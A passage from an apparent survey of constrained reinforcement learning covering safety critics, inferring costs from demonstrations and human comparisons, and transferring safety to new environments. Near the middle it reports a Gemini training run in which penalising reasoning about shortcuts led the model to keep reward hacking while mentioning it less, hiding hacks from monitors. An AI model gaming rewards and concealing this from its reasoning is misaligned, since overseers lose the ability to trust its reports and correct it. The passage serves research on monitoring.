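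A simulated four-legged robot was trained on flat ground, then tested on flat and uneven ground with random pushes and corrupted actions. With the filter, it completed more episodes than with an unfiltered PPO policy or a learned filter that looks only one step ahead. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious. Like other learned filters, this one doesn't guarantee safety, and it wasn't tested on a real robot.

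### Sparse costs and unfamiliar states

A critic trained on data with few collisions predicts few collisions. In COX-Q's navigation tests, the critics underestimated cost early in training, and the agents exceeded the cost limit during both training and testing. Li, Kooij and Spaan conclude that this bias, rather than how the agent explored, was the main bottleneck in these tests.

Ensembles help little at this stage. If no critic has seen a collision, all of them may predict a cost near zero, and their agreement can be mistaken for knowledge. On a task with sparse costs, Wu and colleagues similarly found that their supposedly pessimistic estimate was not pessimistic early in training.

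One remedy is to train the critic on rare failures more often. Ju and colleagues stored unsafe steps in a separate buffer and drew a fixed share of each training batch from it, so that the critic would not forget failures as they became rarer. Tetteh and Fleming drew a quarter of each batch from the highest-cost 10% of recorded steps, but their navigation agents still performed poorly. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the sampling.

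*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) instead adds an artificial cost near unsafe states stored in memory. It increases this cost when the critic has been underestimating costs, which targets the error more directly than general pessimism. The method still needs at least one unsafe experience in memory before it can add this cost.

Critics also fail on actions unlike those in their data. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) trains an agent from a fixed set of recordings and uses a hazard critic to screen candidate actions. The critic classified a non-negligible share of unsafe actions as safe. Some of these errors may be due to what the policy did next rather than to the action itself.

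Disagreement within an ensemble can flag such cases, but only if the critics are different enough. COX-Q pools the predictions of all its critics to stabilize their training, which its designers say may make the critics too similar in unfamiliar situations. They suggest methods that force critics to differ, but have not tested them.

### Conflicting gradients

The two critics often share their first layers, which saves computation and lets both use the same representation of the state. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) does this for an agent that reconfigures a power network. The shared layers then receive a gradient from each critic, and the two may point in opposing directions. If returns are in the thousands and costs are in the tens, the reward critic's gradient can also dominate the cost critic's unless the designer rescales them.

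There is little direct evidence that sharing is harmful, and one result suggests it can help. In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained only to minimise cost avoided almost everything and earned little reward. Sharing a representation with a reward-seeking agent made it less conservative.

Conflict can also arise in the policy update, where one change may raise both reward and cost. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. If the reward gradient is (1, 0) and the direction that improves safety is (−1, 1), the reward gradient becomes (0.5, 0.5), which no longer works against safety. The same projection could be applied to shared layers.

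COX-Q resolves conflicts in the choice of exploratory actions, and its results suggest that the benefit depends on the task. In navigation, conflicts arose in under 10% of early steps, and resolving them made little difference. In a simulated overtaking task, where the agent had to keep cost close to zero, COX-Q never ran out of time in 2,000 test drives, while a similar method that did not resolve conflicts ran out of time 887 times. The two had almost the same number of collisions, 99 and 97. These figures come from a single training run per method.

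### Pessimism and idle agents

An agent can avoid nearly all cost by doing nothing. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some methods achieve low costs by staying in safe areas and never finishing the task. Pessimism can make this behavior permanent, because an agent that avoids an action never collects the data that would show the action is safe.

McCarthy and colleagues demonstrate this in a small maze. A short path costs 2, or 20 when a guard is present, which happens in 10% or 15% of episodes. A longer path costs 4. The cost limit of 5 applies to the worst 5% of episodes, so the long path is correct. WCSAC learned to take the long path in only 60% of training runs when the chance of a guard was 15%, and in only 30% when it was 10%. In the failed runs that McCarthy and colleagues describe, the agent took neither path, apparently because its critic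 overestimated the cost of the long one.

Their remedy, ORAC, uses optimistic estimates to gather data and pessimistic estimates to update the policy. During exploration, it adds the ensemble's disagreement to the predicted reward and subtracts it from the predicted cost, which draws the agent towards states where its predictions are uncertain. ORAC found the long path in 100% and 80% of runs.

Optimistic exploration can lead to more accidents during training. In the driving tests, a version of ORAC had 3,215 collisions and road departures while learning to overtake, compared with 1,665 for COX-Q, which shortens an exploratory step if the predicted cost would exceed the limit. ORAC also ran out of time in 887 test drives, so optimistic exploration alone did not prevent an overcautious policy. COX-Q did better on both measures, but it relies on the cost critic to decide when to shorten a step,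 and that critic is least accurate early in training.

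## Where the cost signal comes from and how it can be wrong

Even a critic that predicts cost perfectly protects only against what the cost measures. If the delivery robot counts only impacts on its front bumper as collisions, the cost excludes a cyclist who swerves to avoid the robot and falls. Some designers write the cost by hand or record accidents as they happen. Others infer it from demonstrations or human judgements, usually because they cannot write down everything that makes behaviour unsafe.

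### Behaviour rates and accident labels

A designer who writes a cost by hand also has to choose its limit, and a limit of 25 on some mixture of torques and distances means little to anyone. Roy and colleagues point out that the developers of FOCOPS first trained an agent without constraints to see what costs were typical. They propose using only indicator costs, which are 1 when the agent shows a certain behaviour and 0 otherwise. Dividing the expected total by the sum of the discount factors then gives a rate:

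J_c(π) / (1 + γ + γ² + …) = discounted share of steps with the behaviour

The limit becomes a proportion between 0 and 1, which a designer can state directly. In the main test, a video-game character has to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time. It also has to stay out of lava 99% of the time and have energy left 99% of the time. To require a behaviour instead of forbidding it, the designer replaces the indicator I with 1 − I. Flipping the sign of an ordinary penalty would turn it into a bonus, and the agent might delay finishing the episode to collect more bonuses.

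Roy and colleagues first tried fixed penalties, with seven candidate weights per requirement. With only the marker requirement, all seven weights produced agents that met it. When they added the lava requirement, only 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. They then used a Lagrangian method to train an agent under five behaviour limits. It met all five but never learned to reach the goal. They fixed this by adding a limit that required the agent to succeed in at least 99% of episodes, and the multiplier for this limit could also raise the weight on the task reward. The agent then reached the goal and stayed within every limit. The comparison is not quite even, because these runs lasted 10 million steps and the penalty runs lasted 3 million. But the Lagrangian method did not require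 the designer to search for penalty weights.

A limit on a rate is still a limit on an average, so it can hide rare episodes of severe harm.

Other designers record only accidents. Such labels are hard to dispute, but they are rare and leave out near misses. If a policy crashes in an average of one in 1,000 episodes, a test of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no crash. A label on a whole episode also doesn't identify the action that caused the harm, so the agent has to work that out from many episodes.

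### Inferring a constraint from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover a constraint from recordings of an expert doing the task safely. As *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the designer already knows the reward and wants to learn the constraint. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward and assumes there is no constraint.

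Suppose a human courier is rewarded on the same scale as the robot but always takes the slow route. The fast route would earn 4 more points per trip, so something other than reward must be keeping the courier off it. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the general rule that an action must violate the constraint if it would earn more than the expert's choices but the expert never takes it. Otherwise, the expert could earn more by taking it.

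Most methods alternate between fitting a policy and fitting a constraint:

1. Start with a guess at the cost, such as zero everywhere.
2. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can within the limit, using the current cost.
3. Raise the cost where this policy goes and the expert does not, while keeping the demonstrations within the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy behaves like the expert.

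In the courier example, the first policy takes the fast route. Step 3 raises the cost of that route, so the second policy takes the slow one and the loop stops. In larger problems, a new policy may repeat an old violation, so *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) raises the cost of a mixture of the policies found so far.

If step 2 uses a Lagrangian method, the loop adjusts three things at once, the cost, its multiplier and the policy:

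max over c, max over λ, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

Here π_E is the expert's policy and J(π, r − λc) is the expected return on the combined reward. Training adjusts the cost c and multiplier λ to increase the expert's return relative to the learner's, and adjusts the learner's policy to reduce that difference.

Many methods choose the cost by maximum likelihood. They assume the expert never breaks the constraint and otherwise picks each course of action with probability proportional to exp(return). If both routes are permitted, this model gives the slow route a probability of e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹⁰), or 1.8%, so ten slow trips in a row would be almost impossible. If the constraint rules out the fast route, the slow route's probability is 100%. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an early method by Scobee and Sastry that starts with no bans and keeps adding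 whichever ban raises the likelihood most.

### Why many constraints fit the same data

Maximizing likelihood alone leads to too many bans. Suppose there is a third route that earns 5. The courier has no reason to take it, whether or not it is dangerous. But once the fast route is banned, banning the third raises the probability of ten slow trips from 4% to 100%. Maximum likelihood therefore favours forbidding everything the expert did not do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version that subtracts a penalty for the size of the set of bans, with a weight that the designer has to choose.

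Demonstrations also don't show why something is banned. The courier may avoid the fast route because of its pedestrians or because of its speed limit. A cost on either would explain the same trips, but the two costs could lead to different behaviour in another town. The scale of the cost is also undetermined, because the formula above contains only the product λc, and doubling c while halving λ leaves it unchanged.

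The assumed reward may also be wrong. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. If the courier takes the slow route for the view, a method that assumes the courier only wants to arrive quickly will wrongly infer that the fast route is dangerous.

Because λ and c enter only as a product, a designer can skip the constraint and infer a correction to the reward instead. Yue and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples this needs that is lower than the bound for inferring a constraint by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Such bounds can be loose, so the actual reduction may be far smaller. The correction may also fail to keep the agent safe in a new environment.

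### Inferred constraints in practice

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, tested several methods on four simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. For each task, a person steered the robot with a keyboard to produce 40 demonstrations, none of which incurred any cost. The agents had to learn safe behaviour from these demonstrations and the task reward.

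Two of the methods, ICRL and VICRL, infer constraints. ICRL judges a whole trajectory by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps are safe. This can be far too strict, since 500 steps that are each rated 99% likely to be safe give a product of 0.7%.

SafeQIL, an algorithm by Papadopoulos and Vouros, uses a classifier to estimate how closely each state resembles the demonstrated ones, rather than inferring an explicit constraint. The critic learns from the task reward in familiar states and from a penalty in unfamiliar ones. Training also lowers an unfamiliar state's value when that value exceeds that of a matched demonstrated state. The agent can still learn to return to safety after straying, because the penalties stop once it is back in familiar states.

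The table gives average reward, followed by average cost per episode. SAC is an ordinary algorithm with no constraint.

| Task | SAC | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5, 49.2 | 21.9, 63.0 | 5.3, 34.2 | 11.4, 0 |
| PointCircle2 | 58.8, 392.2 | 26.3, 5.5 | 27.1, 29.3 | 24.3, 0 |
| CarButton1 | 19.5, 299.3 | −14.1, 34.7 | −3.8, 70.1 | 14.1, 0 |
| CarPush2 | 1.5, 245.4 | −9.1, 55.8 | −0.6, 57.2 | 7.5, 0 |

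On PointGoal1, where the robot moves among several obstacles, VICRL had a higher cost than the agent with no constraint, as did ICRL in one of its two configurations (62.6). Both methods build on PPO, which had a cost of 57.2 or 61.0 without constraints, depending on its settings. The inferred constraints therefore probably had little effect, rather than making the agent more dangerous. VICRL did much better on PointCircle2, where the only danger is crossing a boundary.

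SafeQIL had a lower cost than SAC on every task, but its cost stayed well above the human's cost of zero. It earned less than half the human's reward on PointGoal1, and its reward was negative on both car tasks. The averages are rough because each method had only three training runs. On CarButton1, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost was 73, which was larger than the mean. Papadopoulos and Vouros also tuned the methods for a good trade-off between reward and true cost, which a designer without access to the true cost could not do.

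### Inferring a cost from comparisons

Comparisons are usually cheaper to collect than demonstrations. A person looks at two episodes, picks the safer one and labels each as safe or unsafe. The standard Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train cost models for language models, relates these judgements to an estimated total cost Ĉ for each episode:

P(episode 1 preferred to episode 2) = σ(Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁)

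P(episode 1 labelled safe) = σ(−Ĉ₁)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Training fits Ĉ to the recorded judgements, and the agent then has to keep its average estimated cost at or below zero.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) object that this model learns the order of episodes but not how much worse the bad ones are. One collision often leads to others, so a few episodes can have very high costs. Suppose nine episodes each have a true cost of 10 and a tenth has a cost of 150. The average is 24, which exceeds a limit of 20. A model that estimates −1 for each of the nine and 2 for the tenth ranks and labels every episode correctly, but its estimates average −0.7, so the policy appears safe.

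Their method, PbCRL, replaces σ(Ĉ) with σ(Ĉ − δ) as the probability that an episode is unsafe. This pushes the estimates for unsafe episodes further above zero. During policy training, the algorithm collects some new labels and adjusts δ so that the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share. The correction is indirect because matching the share doesn't measure how severe those episodes are.

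They compared PbCRL with the standard model, with a more cautious method called RLSF, and with an agent trained on the true cost. The table gives return and then true cost, both averaged over five runs.

| Task (cost limit) | True cost known | PbCRL | Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.5, 20.7 | 23.4, 18.5 | 24.3, 27.0 | 5.8, 8.2 |
| Push (35) | 4.8, 36.2 | 3.2, 34.9 | 4.1, 41.9 | 1.1, 20.1 |
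| Button (40) | 9.0, 38.3 | 8.7, 37.5 | 9.0, 50.8 | −2.0, 4.3 |

The Bradley–Terry agents exceeded the limits on these tasks by 20% to 35%, even though their learned costs indicated they were safe. They also exceeded the limit on two of three locomotion tasks. PbCRL's average cost was within the limit on all six tasks.

That success depended on fresh labels. When Li and colleagues trained the cost model only on data collected beforehand, the true cost exceeded the limits on both Goal (22.7) and Push (37.5). The starting value of δ also mattered, and they compared candidate values using the true cost. The method also assumes that human judgements are free of noise and inconsistency, which is optimistic for a question as subjective as whether a manoeuvre was safe.

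### When the cost is incomplete

These failures support the objection that separating safety from reward moves the specification problem without removing it. Roy and colleagues themselves warn that an arbitrary cost function can lead to unforeseen behaviour. Training under a cost limit favours behaviour that earns reward while adding little to the recorded cost, and the limit does not discourage harm that the cost function omits.

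Suppose the delivery robot can also drive along the pavement, which earns 9 per trip with 0.01 recorded collisions. On the pavement, its trailer also knocks over 0.3 pedestrians per trip, which go unrecorded because the only sensor is on the front bumper. Without a limit, the robot always takes the fast route and has 0.2 collisions per trip. Under a limit of 0.05, it takes the pavement on 79% of trips and the fast route on the rest. It then records 0.05 collisions per trip, but the true figure is about 0.29, so the limit has made the robot more dangerous than it was without one.

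The choice of 0.05 is also a value judgement. Inferring the constraint from people leaves that judgement to the courier whose caution the robot copies, or to the annotators who decide which episodes count as safe. In either case, the pedestrians who bear the risk may have no say.

Google reported a real example of a penalty on the wrong measure in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a language model's written reasoning. Training therefore discouraged the model from writing about shortcuts, whether or not it took them. Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), calls these shortcuts reward hacks. Hacking-related words became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more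 frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who judged safety by the model's wording would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without a penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty suppressed them. It is less clear whether the penalty also increased the hacking, which may have grown anyway as training went on. The run was small and not part of any production model. It used a penalty rather than a cost limit, but a limit on the same measure would have had the same flaw.

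### Checking and repairing the cost

A separate cost is easier to audit and correct, which is the best reply to the objection. The delivery firm can compare recorded collisions with injury claims, notice the discrepancy and fit a sensor to the trailer. The pavement route then has 0.31 recorded collisions per trip and earns less than the fast route, so the robot stops using it. The firm doesn't have to change the delivery reward or the limit. If it later decides that the limit of 0.05 is too high, it can lower the limit without changing anything else.

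Part of this advantage comes from recording the cost separately rather than from limiting it. A designer who trains with a fixed penalty can also log reward and cost separately and check the cost against outside evidence.

Either way, an audit needs a measure of harm that training does not optimise. A cost that training keeps under a limit is itself a training signal, so it cannot serve as its own check. Injury claims provide a separate measure for the robot, and Google could detect the unmentioned hacks because it examined the model's solutions as well as its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quotes the company's policy of not training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, so that the model's reasoning remains useful for monitoring.

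## Carrying safety over to new tasks and environments

An agent that has learned to avoid harm in one setting may later face a new task or environment. If it learns safety again from scratch, it repeats the accidents it learned from the first time. Designers prefer to let it have those accidents where they do little damage, usually in a simulator or laboratory (the source environment), and then transfer what it learned to the place where accidents matter (the target environment).

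### What carries over and what changes

In a new task or environment, an agent can reuse its policy, its safety critic, a constraint inferred from demonstrations or its Lagrange multiplier. The new setting may have a different task reward, different obstacles or different dynamics. When the dynamics change, the same action has different effects, for example because a robot carries a heavier load or the floor is more slippery.

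The delivery firm's fast route has 0.2 collisions per trip in the first town and 0.1 in the second. Under a limit of 0.05, the best policy takes the fast route on 21% of trips in the first town and 44% in the second, and the correct multipliers are about 21 and 44. How safe the robot is in a new town therefore depends on what it carries over. The table gives the collisions per trip if the robot carries over one thing and learns nothing further.

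| Carried over | First town to second | Second town to first |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.029 | 0.094 |
| Safety critic | 0.029 | 0.094 |
| Multiplier | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Ban on the fast route | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A policy from the more dangerous town is safe in the other one, but a policy moved the other way causes collisions at almost twice the permitted rate. A robot that plans with its old critic's collision rates chooses the same mix of routes, so it gets the same results. The multiplier fails in the opposite direction, because at 21 points per collision the robot always takes the fast route in the second town, as it did with a fixed penalty of 30. The ban is safe in both towns, but under it the robot earns 6 points per trip in the second town, when it could earn 7.8 within the limit.

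### Measuring a transfer

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, adapted two measures from ordinary transfer learning. The safety jump-start compares the agent's first costs in the target environment with those of an agent that starts from scratch. The time to safety is how long an agent takes to get within the cost limit. Formal definitions followed in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025):

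safety jump-start = E[ (C_transfer − C_scratch) / C_scratch ]

time to safety = the first episode from which every episode stays within the limit

Each C is the cost of the first episode or the cost limit, whichever is higher. Suppose the limit is 10, and the first episode has a cost of 200 for the agent trained from scratch and 50 for the transferred agent. The jump-start is then −75%. The best possible jump-start in this case is −95%, which a transferred agent gets if its first episode stays within the limit. If the transferred agent becomes safe at episode 40 and the other at episode 300, transfer saves 260 episodes.

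Both papers also measure how fast the agent learns the task, because in most environments an agent can get an excellent jump-start by standing still. Neither measure includes accidents in the source environment, which is reasonable only if those accidents are harmless.

### From walls to poles and people

In *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Knight and Achiam (2020) trained simulated robots to travel down a long, cluttered hallway using a depth camera. The robots earned reward for moving forward and incurred cost for touching an obstacle. In the source environment, the obstacles were walls that shifted slightly between episodes. One target environment had poles instead, and the other had simulated people replaying recorded human movements. The Point robot controlled its speed and heading directly, while the four-legged Doggo also had to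 learn to walk.

The agents used a Lagrangian method with a limit of 0.01 per step, or 10 over a full episode of 1,000 steps. The table gives return and then cost. The "zero-shot" agents trained only among walls.

| Robot and obstacles | Trained from scratch in the target | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 1090, 0.4 | 756, 1000 |
| Point, people | 1040, 16 | 935, 5.5 |
| Doggo, poles | 800, 1.8 | 877, 3.1 |
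| Doggo, people | 965, 2.2 | 946, 3.9 |

In three of the four transfers, the cost stayed between 3 and 6, and among people the transferred Point robot had a lower cost than the one trained there. But among poles, the Point robot had a cost of 1,000, the same as a robot would get by touching an obstacle at every step. Knight and Achiam warn that a robot that has never seen round objects can get stuck trying to pass between poles.

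Among people, the robot incurs a cost only the first time it touches each person. If each first touch costs 1, Point's cost of 5.5 is within the limit but means that it bumps into five or six different people on its way down the hallway, which few warehouses would accept.

The transferred Doggo agents then continued training in the target environments. They reached returns similar to those of agents trained there from the start, while accumulating far less cost. Knight and Achiam attribute this mostly to the similarity between the environments.

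They also found it crucial to give the policy its latest reward and cost as inputs. The robot then learned to step back after touching something. Without this information, a small error in its predictions could leave it leaning against a wall and incurring cost at every step.

### A safety critic that moves with the agent

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) presents SQRL, a method that transfers both a policy and a safety critic to new tasks. The designer supplies only a label for failures, such as falls, which end the episode. In the source environment, the critic learns to predict the probability of a future failure, discounted by a factor γ so that later failures count less. With γ = 0.95, a certain fall 32 steps ahead scores only 0.19, so a threshold of 0.2 would allow the action.

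SQRL then masks risky actions. The agent samples several actions from its policy, discards those that the critic scores above a threshold ε, and chooses among the rest in proportion to their probability under the policy. If all of them score above ε, it takes the one with the lowest score. During training on the new task, a Lagrange multiplier also pushes the policy towards actions that score below ε.

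If its training data include episodes from early, unsafe policies, the critic can rate a safe action as dangerous because of what those policies did next. SQRL therefore trains the critic on episodes in which the mask was already active. In the source environment, the agent also deliberately picks actions just below the threshold so the critic learns where the boundary lies.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent tries on the new task stays below the threshold, under four assumptions:

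1. The critic predicts the true probability of failure.
2. An action that can lead directly to failure does so with probability greater than ε.
3. The source data cover every state and action that the agent meets in the target.
4. Every safe state has an action that leads to another safe state.

They make these assumptions only for the proof, and the experiments do not satisfy them. Some are unrealistic for physical machines. For example, a car moving too fast to stop before a wall violates the fourth. The third is the most likely to fail in a new task, since a robot that must run faster will pass through postures it never took at lower speed.

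The tests used a harder task in the second stage than in the first. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. With SQRL, it fell in about 5% of episodes while learning the faster gait, and an unconstrained agent fell about three times as often. Both agents had already trained at the lower speed, so the comparison isolates what the critic adds to the transferred policy. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between lava pits, the SQRL agent fell in 1% of episodes.

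The critic sometimes made the agent too cautious. A simulated hand that had to rotate a cube further than before dropped it less often with SQRL than with any other method, but the unconstrained agent rotated it better. The designer can adjust this trade-off by changing the threshold ε. In the navigation task, an agent with ε = 0.05 walked around the lava, while one with ε = 0.2 went between the pits.

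### Successor features

An ordinary critic mixes two kinds of knowledge, where the agent will go and how good or bad it is to be there. Successor features keep them apart. The method describes each step by a list of features φ(s, a), and assumes that reward and cost are weighted sums of these features, φ · w_r and φ · w_c. The successor features are the expected discounted totals:

ψ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

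The reward critic is ψ · w_r and the cost critic is ψ · w_c. If the reward or cost changes, the agent only has to learn new weights.

Suppose the delivery robot's fast route passes 20 road crossings, while the slow route passes one crossing and ten shop doors. Each crossing causes 0.01 collisions on average and the doors cause none, which gives the usual rates of 0.2 and 0.01 collisions per trip. Then the shops start opening their doors onto the pavement, and each door causes 0.03 collisions on average. Once the robot has learned this new weight for doors, it can calculate that the slow route now averages 0.31 collisions per trip, because it already knows how many doors it will pass.

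Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, use this to draw on several old policies at once. Their method, SFT-CoP, scores each possible action under every old policy i by

ψᵢ(s, a) · w_r − λ ψᵢ(s, a) · w_c

and takes the action with the highest score. Their bound on the loss from transfer grows with the difference between the old and new rewards, and also with the error in λ. To estimate λ without training on the new task, SFT-CoP runs the usual dual update over the old policies only, which requires some mixture of them to meet the new limit.

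On a grid world and two simulated robot tasks, SFT-CoP generally had fewer failures than other transfer methods. In the grid world, estimating λ afresh led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1, in line with the bound. Feng and colleagues also added objects that gave a reward only 5% of the time. A method that avoids variable returns did not collect them, because it treated an uncertain reward like an uncertain danger. SFT-CoP did collect them, because its cost was separate from its reward.

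SafeDSR, a method by Girstl and colleagues, deals with hazards that move. An agent first learned to cross a room around a diamond-shaped area where every step had a cost. The costly area then became either a large square or everything outside the diamond. In both cases, retraining only the reward and cost weights was enough for the agent to find a suitable path. The evidence is mainly plots of the agent's paths in a two-dimensional world with four possible moves.

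The inverted diamond also showed that agents that have learned to avoid an area have poor features for it, because they have little experience there. In some cases, training the whole network further made the agent worse. Training the features beforehand on random observations from the whole room generally helped, and Girstl and colleagues compare this to giving a warehouse robot pictures of the empty warehouse.

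### Guides and students

Like successor features, the method of Yang and colleagues assumes that the dynamics stay the same. They train an agent called the guide in a source environment that has costs but no task reward. To stop it from standing still, they reward it for the distance it moves. Once the target task is known, a new agent, the student, starts to learn it. In each episode, the student controls the robot until the first cost, and then the guide takes over until the end. The student also earns extra reward for imitating the guide, but this shrinks as the student becomes safer.

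They prove that any policy that is safe in the source is also safe in the target if two conditions hold. The source's cost limit must be no higher than the target's, and ignoring information that only the target provides, such as the position of a goal, must not change any predicted cost. In three navigation tasks, the student and guide together stayed safe throughout training. The only other method that did so used an expert that already knew the target task.

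When agents that had learned to explore safely were simply trained further with a new reward for reaching a goal, they were no safer than agents without earlier training, and sometimes did worse. This seems to contradict the hallway results, where continued training preserved safety. A likely explanation is that the hallway robots kept the same reward throughout, so they never had to unlearn their earlier behaviour.

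Zubia and colleagues extend the guide to changed dynamics. They consider a target whose dynamics could be anything within a bounded set, and prove that there is some distance δ such that a guide that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the source is also safe under every possible target. The proof sets δ to the largest distance between the source and any possible target. A designer who does not know the target cannot calculate this distance, and it may be so large that no useful guide meets the condition.

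In practice, they make the guide more robust by disturbing its actions during training:

a = (1 − α) × (the guide's action) + α × (a disturbance)

The disturbance is either random noise or chosen by an adversary that tries to raise the cost. The idea is that a robot that copes with a distorted steering command should also cope with a slippery floor. Guides trained with random noise were tested under 64 combinations of mass and friction, each between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original value. The table gives the highest expected cost across these combinations, followed by the average.

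| Noise α | Task 1 (limit 5) | Task 2 (limit 8) | Task 3 (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805, 317 | 863, 269 | 537, 89 |
| 0.12 | 874, 438 | 843, 179 | 90, 34 |
| 0.23 | 2, 0.2 | 91, 22 | 286, 127 |
| 0.29 | 3, 0.1 | 96, 18 | 859, 168 |
| 0.35 | 135, 12 | 272, 59 | 834, 190 |

In task 1, which has a single hazard, two levels of noise produced guides that were safe in all 64 cases. In task 2, noise reduced the worst cost by about 90%, but that cost was still more than ten times the limit. In task 3, which has eight hazards and eight movable vases, several levels of noise made the guide worse. Zubia and colleagues caution that each figure comes from one batch of guides, so the table does not establish which level of noise is best.

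One robust guide was safe under nearly all dynamics in the source but still gave its student a very poor jump-start in the worst target dynamics. For one type of student, first-episode cost fell by an average of 75% to 92%, depending on the task and the noise, but by only 6% to 71% in the worst dynamics. The best single result came from task 2 with a heavy robot on a slippery floor, where the guide trained with α = 0.29 kept its student almost completely safe from the first episode.

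### Uncertainty about the simulator as a cost

Engineers commonly use domain randomisation to move a robot from a simulator to the real world. They train the policy in many versions of the simulator, which differ in properties such as friction and mass, and hope that the real world resembles one of them. When training includes a cost limit d, this method keeps the average cost across the versions within d. The cost in the real world can still exceed d, because the average can be within the limit even when some versions exceed it, and because all the versions may be inaccurate.

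*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the real cost by the average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the gap between simulated and real dynamics. The gap is unknown, so the method estimates it by the simulators' disagreement. At each step, several simulators predict the next state from the same state and action, and the cost becomes

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + β × (variance of the predicted next states)

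where β sets the degree of caution. Suppose four simulators predict that a car will slide 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.5 metres in a sharp turn. The variance is 0.0425, so with β = 10 the turn has an extra cost of 0.425. In a gentle turn, where the predictions differ by a centimetre or two, the extra cost is close to zero. The agent learns to avoid manoeuvres whose outcome the simulators cannot agree on, and any method for enforcing limits can train it.

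The proof that the real cost stays within the limit requires the extra cost to be at least as large as the effect of the true gap between simulation and reality. Disagreement among the simulators does not guarantee this, because simulators that all omit the same factor will agree with each other. SPiDR was the only one of four methods to meet the limit in a simulated racing test of this problem, where the training simulator did not model everything in the test environment.

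The method also worked on a small remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. On both, plain domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but broke it by a wide margin in reality, while SPiDR met it in simulation and in reality. The race car also earned more reward with SPiDR, because it drove more slowly and didn't overshoot the target. On the Go1, As and colleagues also tested RAMU, an existing robust method, at its default settings. RAMU followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. Each policy had only five trials on the car and ten on the Go1, but few other transfer results in this field come from real hardware.

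### Inferred constraints and inferred rewards

A correction to the reward is easier to infer from an expert than a constraint is, but Yue and colleagues show why it can fail in a new environment. Suppose one path earns 2 but passes through an unsafe state, and another earns 1 and is safe. The expert takes the safe path. A correction of −1.2 for the unsafe state explains this choice, because the unsafe path then scores 0.8. In the target environment, the unsafe path earns 2.2 and the safe one 0.8. With the same correction, the unsafe path scores 1.0, so the agent takes it. A constraint that forbids the unsafe state would still rule out that path.

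They prove that an inferred constraint with a limit of zero prevents visits to any state and action that is forbidden in both environments. The constraint does not protect against dangers that exist only in the target environment. If the limit is above zero, the guarantee no longer holds, because the agent may incur the permitted cost anywhere and new dynamics can change how much it incurs. The inferred cost still has an advantage over the correction, because a change in the task reward does not affect it.

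They also compared the two approaches in four grid worlds. The chance of a random move rose from 5% in the source worlds to 10% in the target worlds, and the reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. The inferred corrections led to unsafe policies in the target worlds, while the inferred constraints brought the cost down to zero. The test favours constraints, because a large increase in reward can outweigh a fixed correction. Such an increase is still realistic, much like the delivery firm doubling its fee.

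### Whether safety generalises better than the task

Knowledge about safety should be more widely useful than knowledge about a task. A fall is a failure at any walking speed, and a pedestrian is an obstacle whatever the robot is delivering, so one guide or safety critic can serve many tasks. The results on inferred constraints and successor features also support the idea that a separate statement of what is unsafe remains valid when the reward changes.

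The experiments give much less support to the idea that safe behaviour transfers better than competent behaviour. In two of the clearest failures, competence transferred better than safety. Among poles, the Point robot kept 69% of the return of a robot trained there, but its cost rose from 0.4 to 1,000. With plain domain randomisation, the real Go1 lost no more performance than it did with SPiDR, but it exceeded its cost limit.

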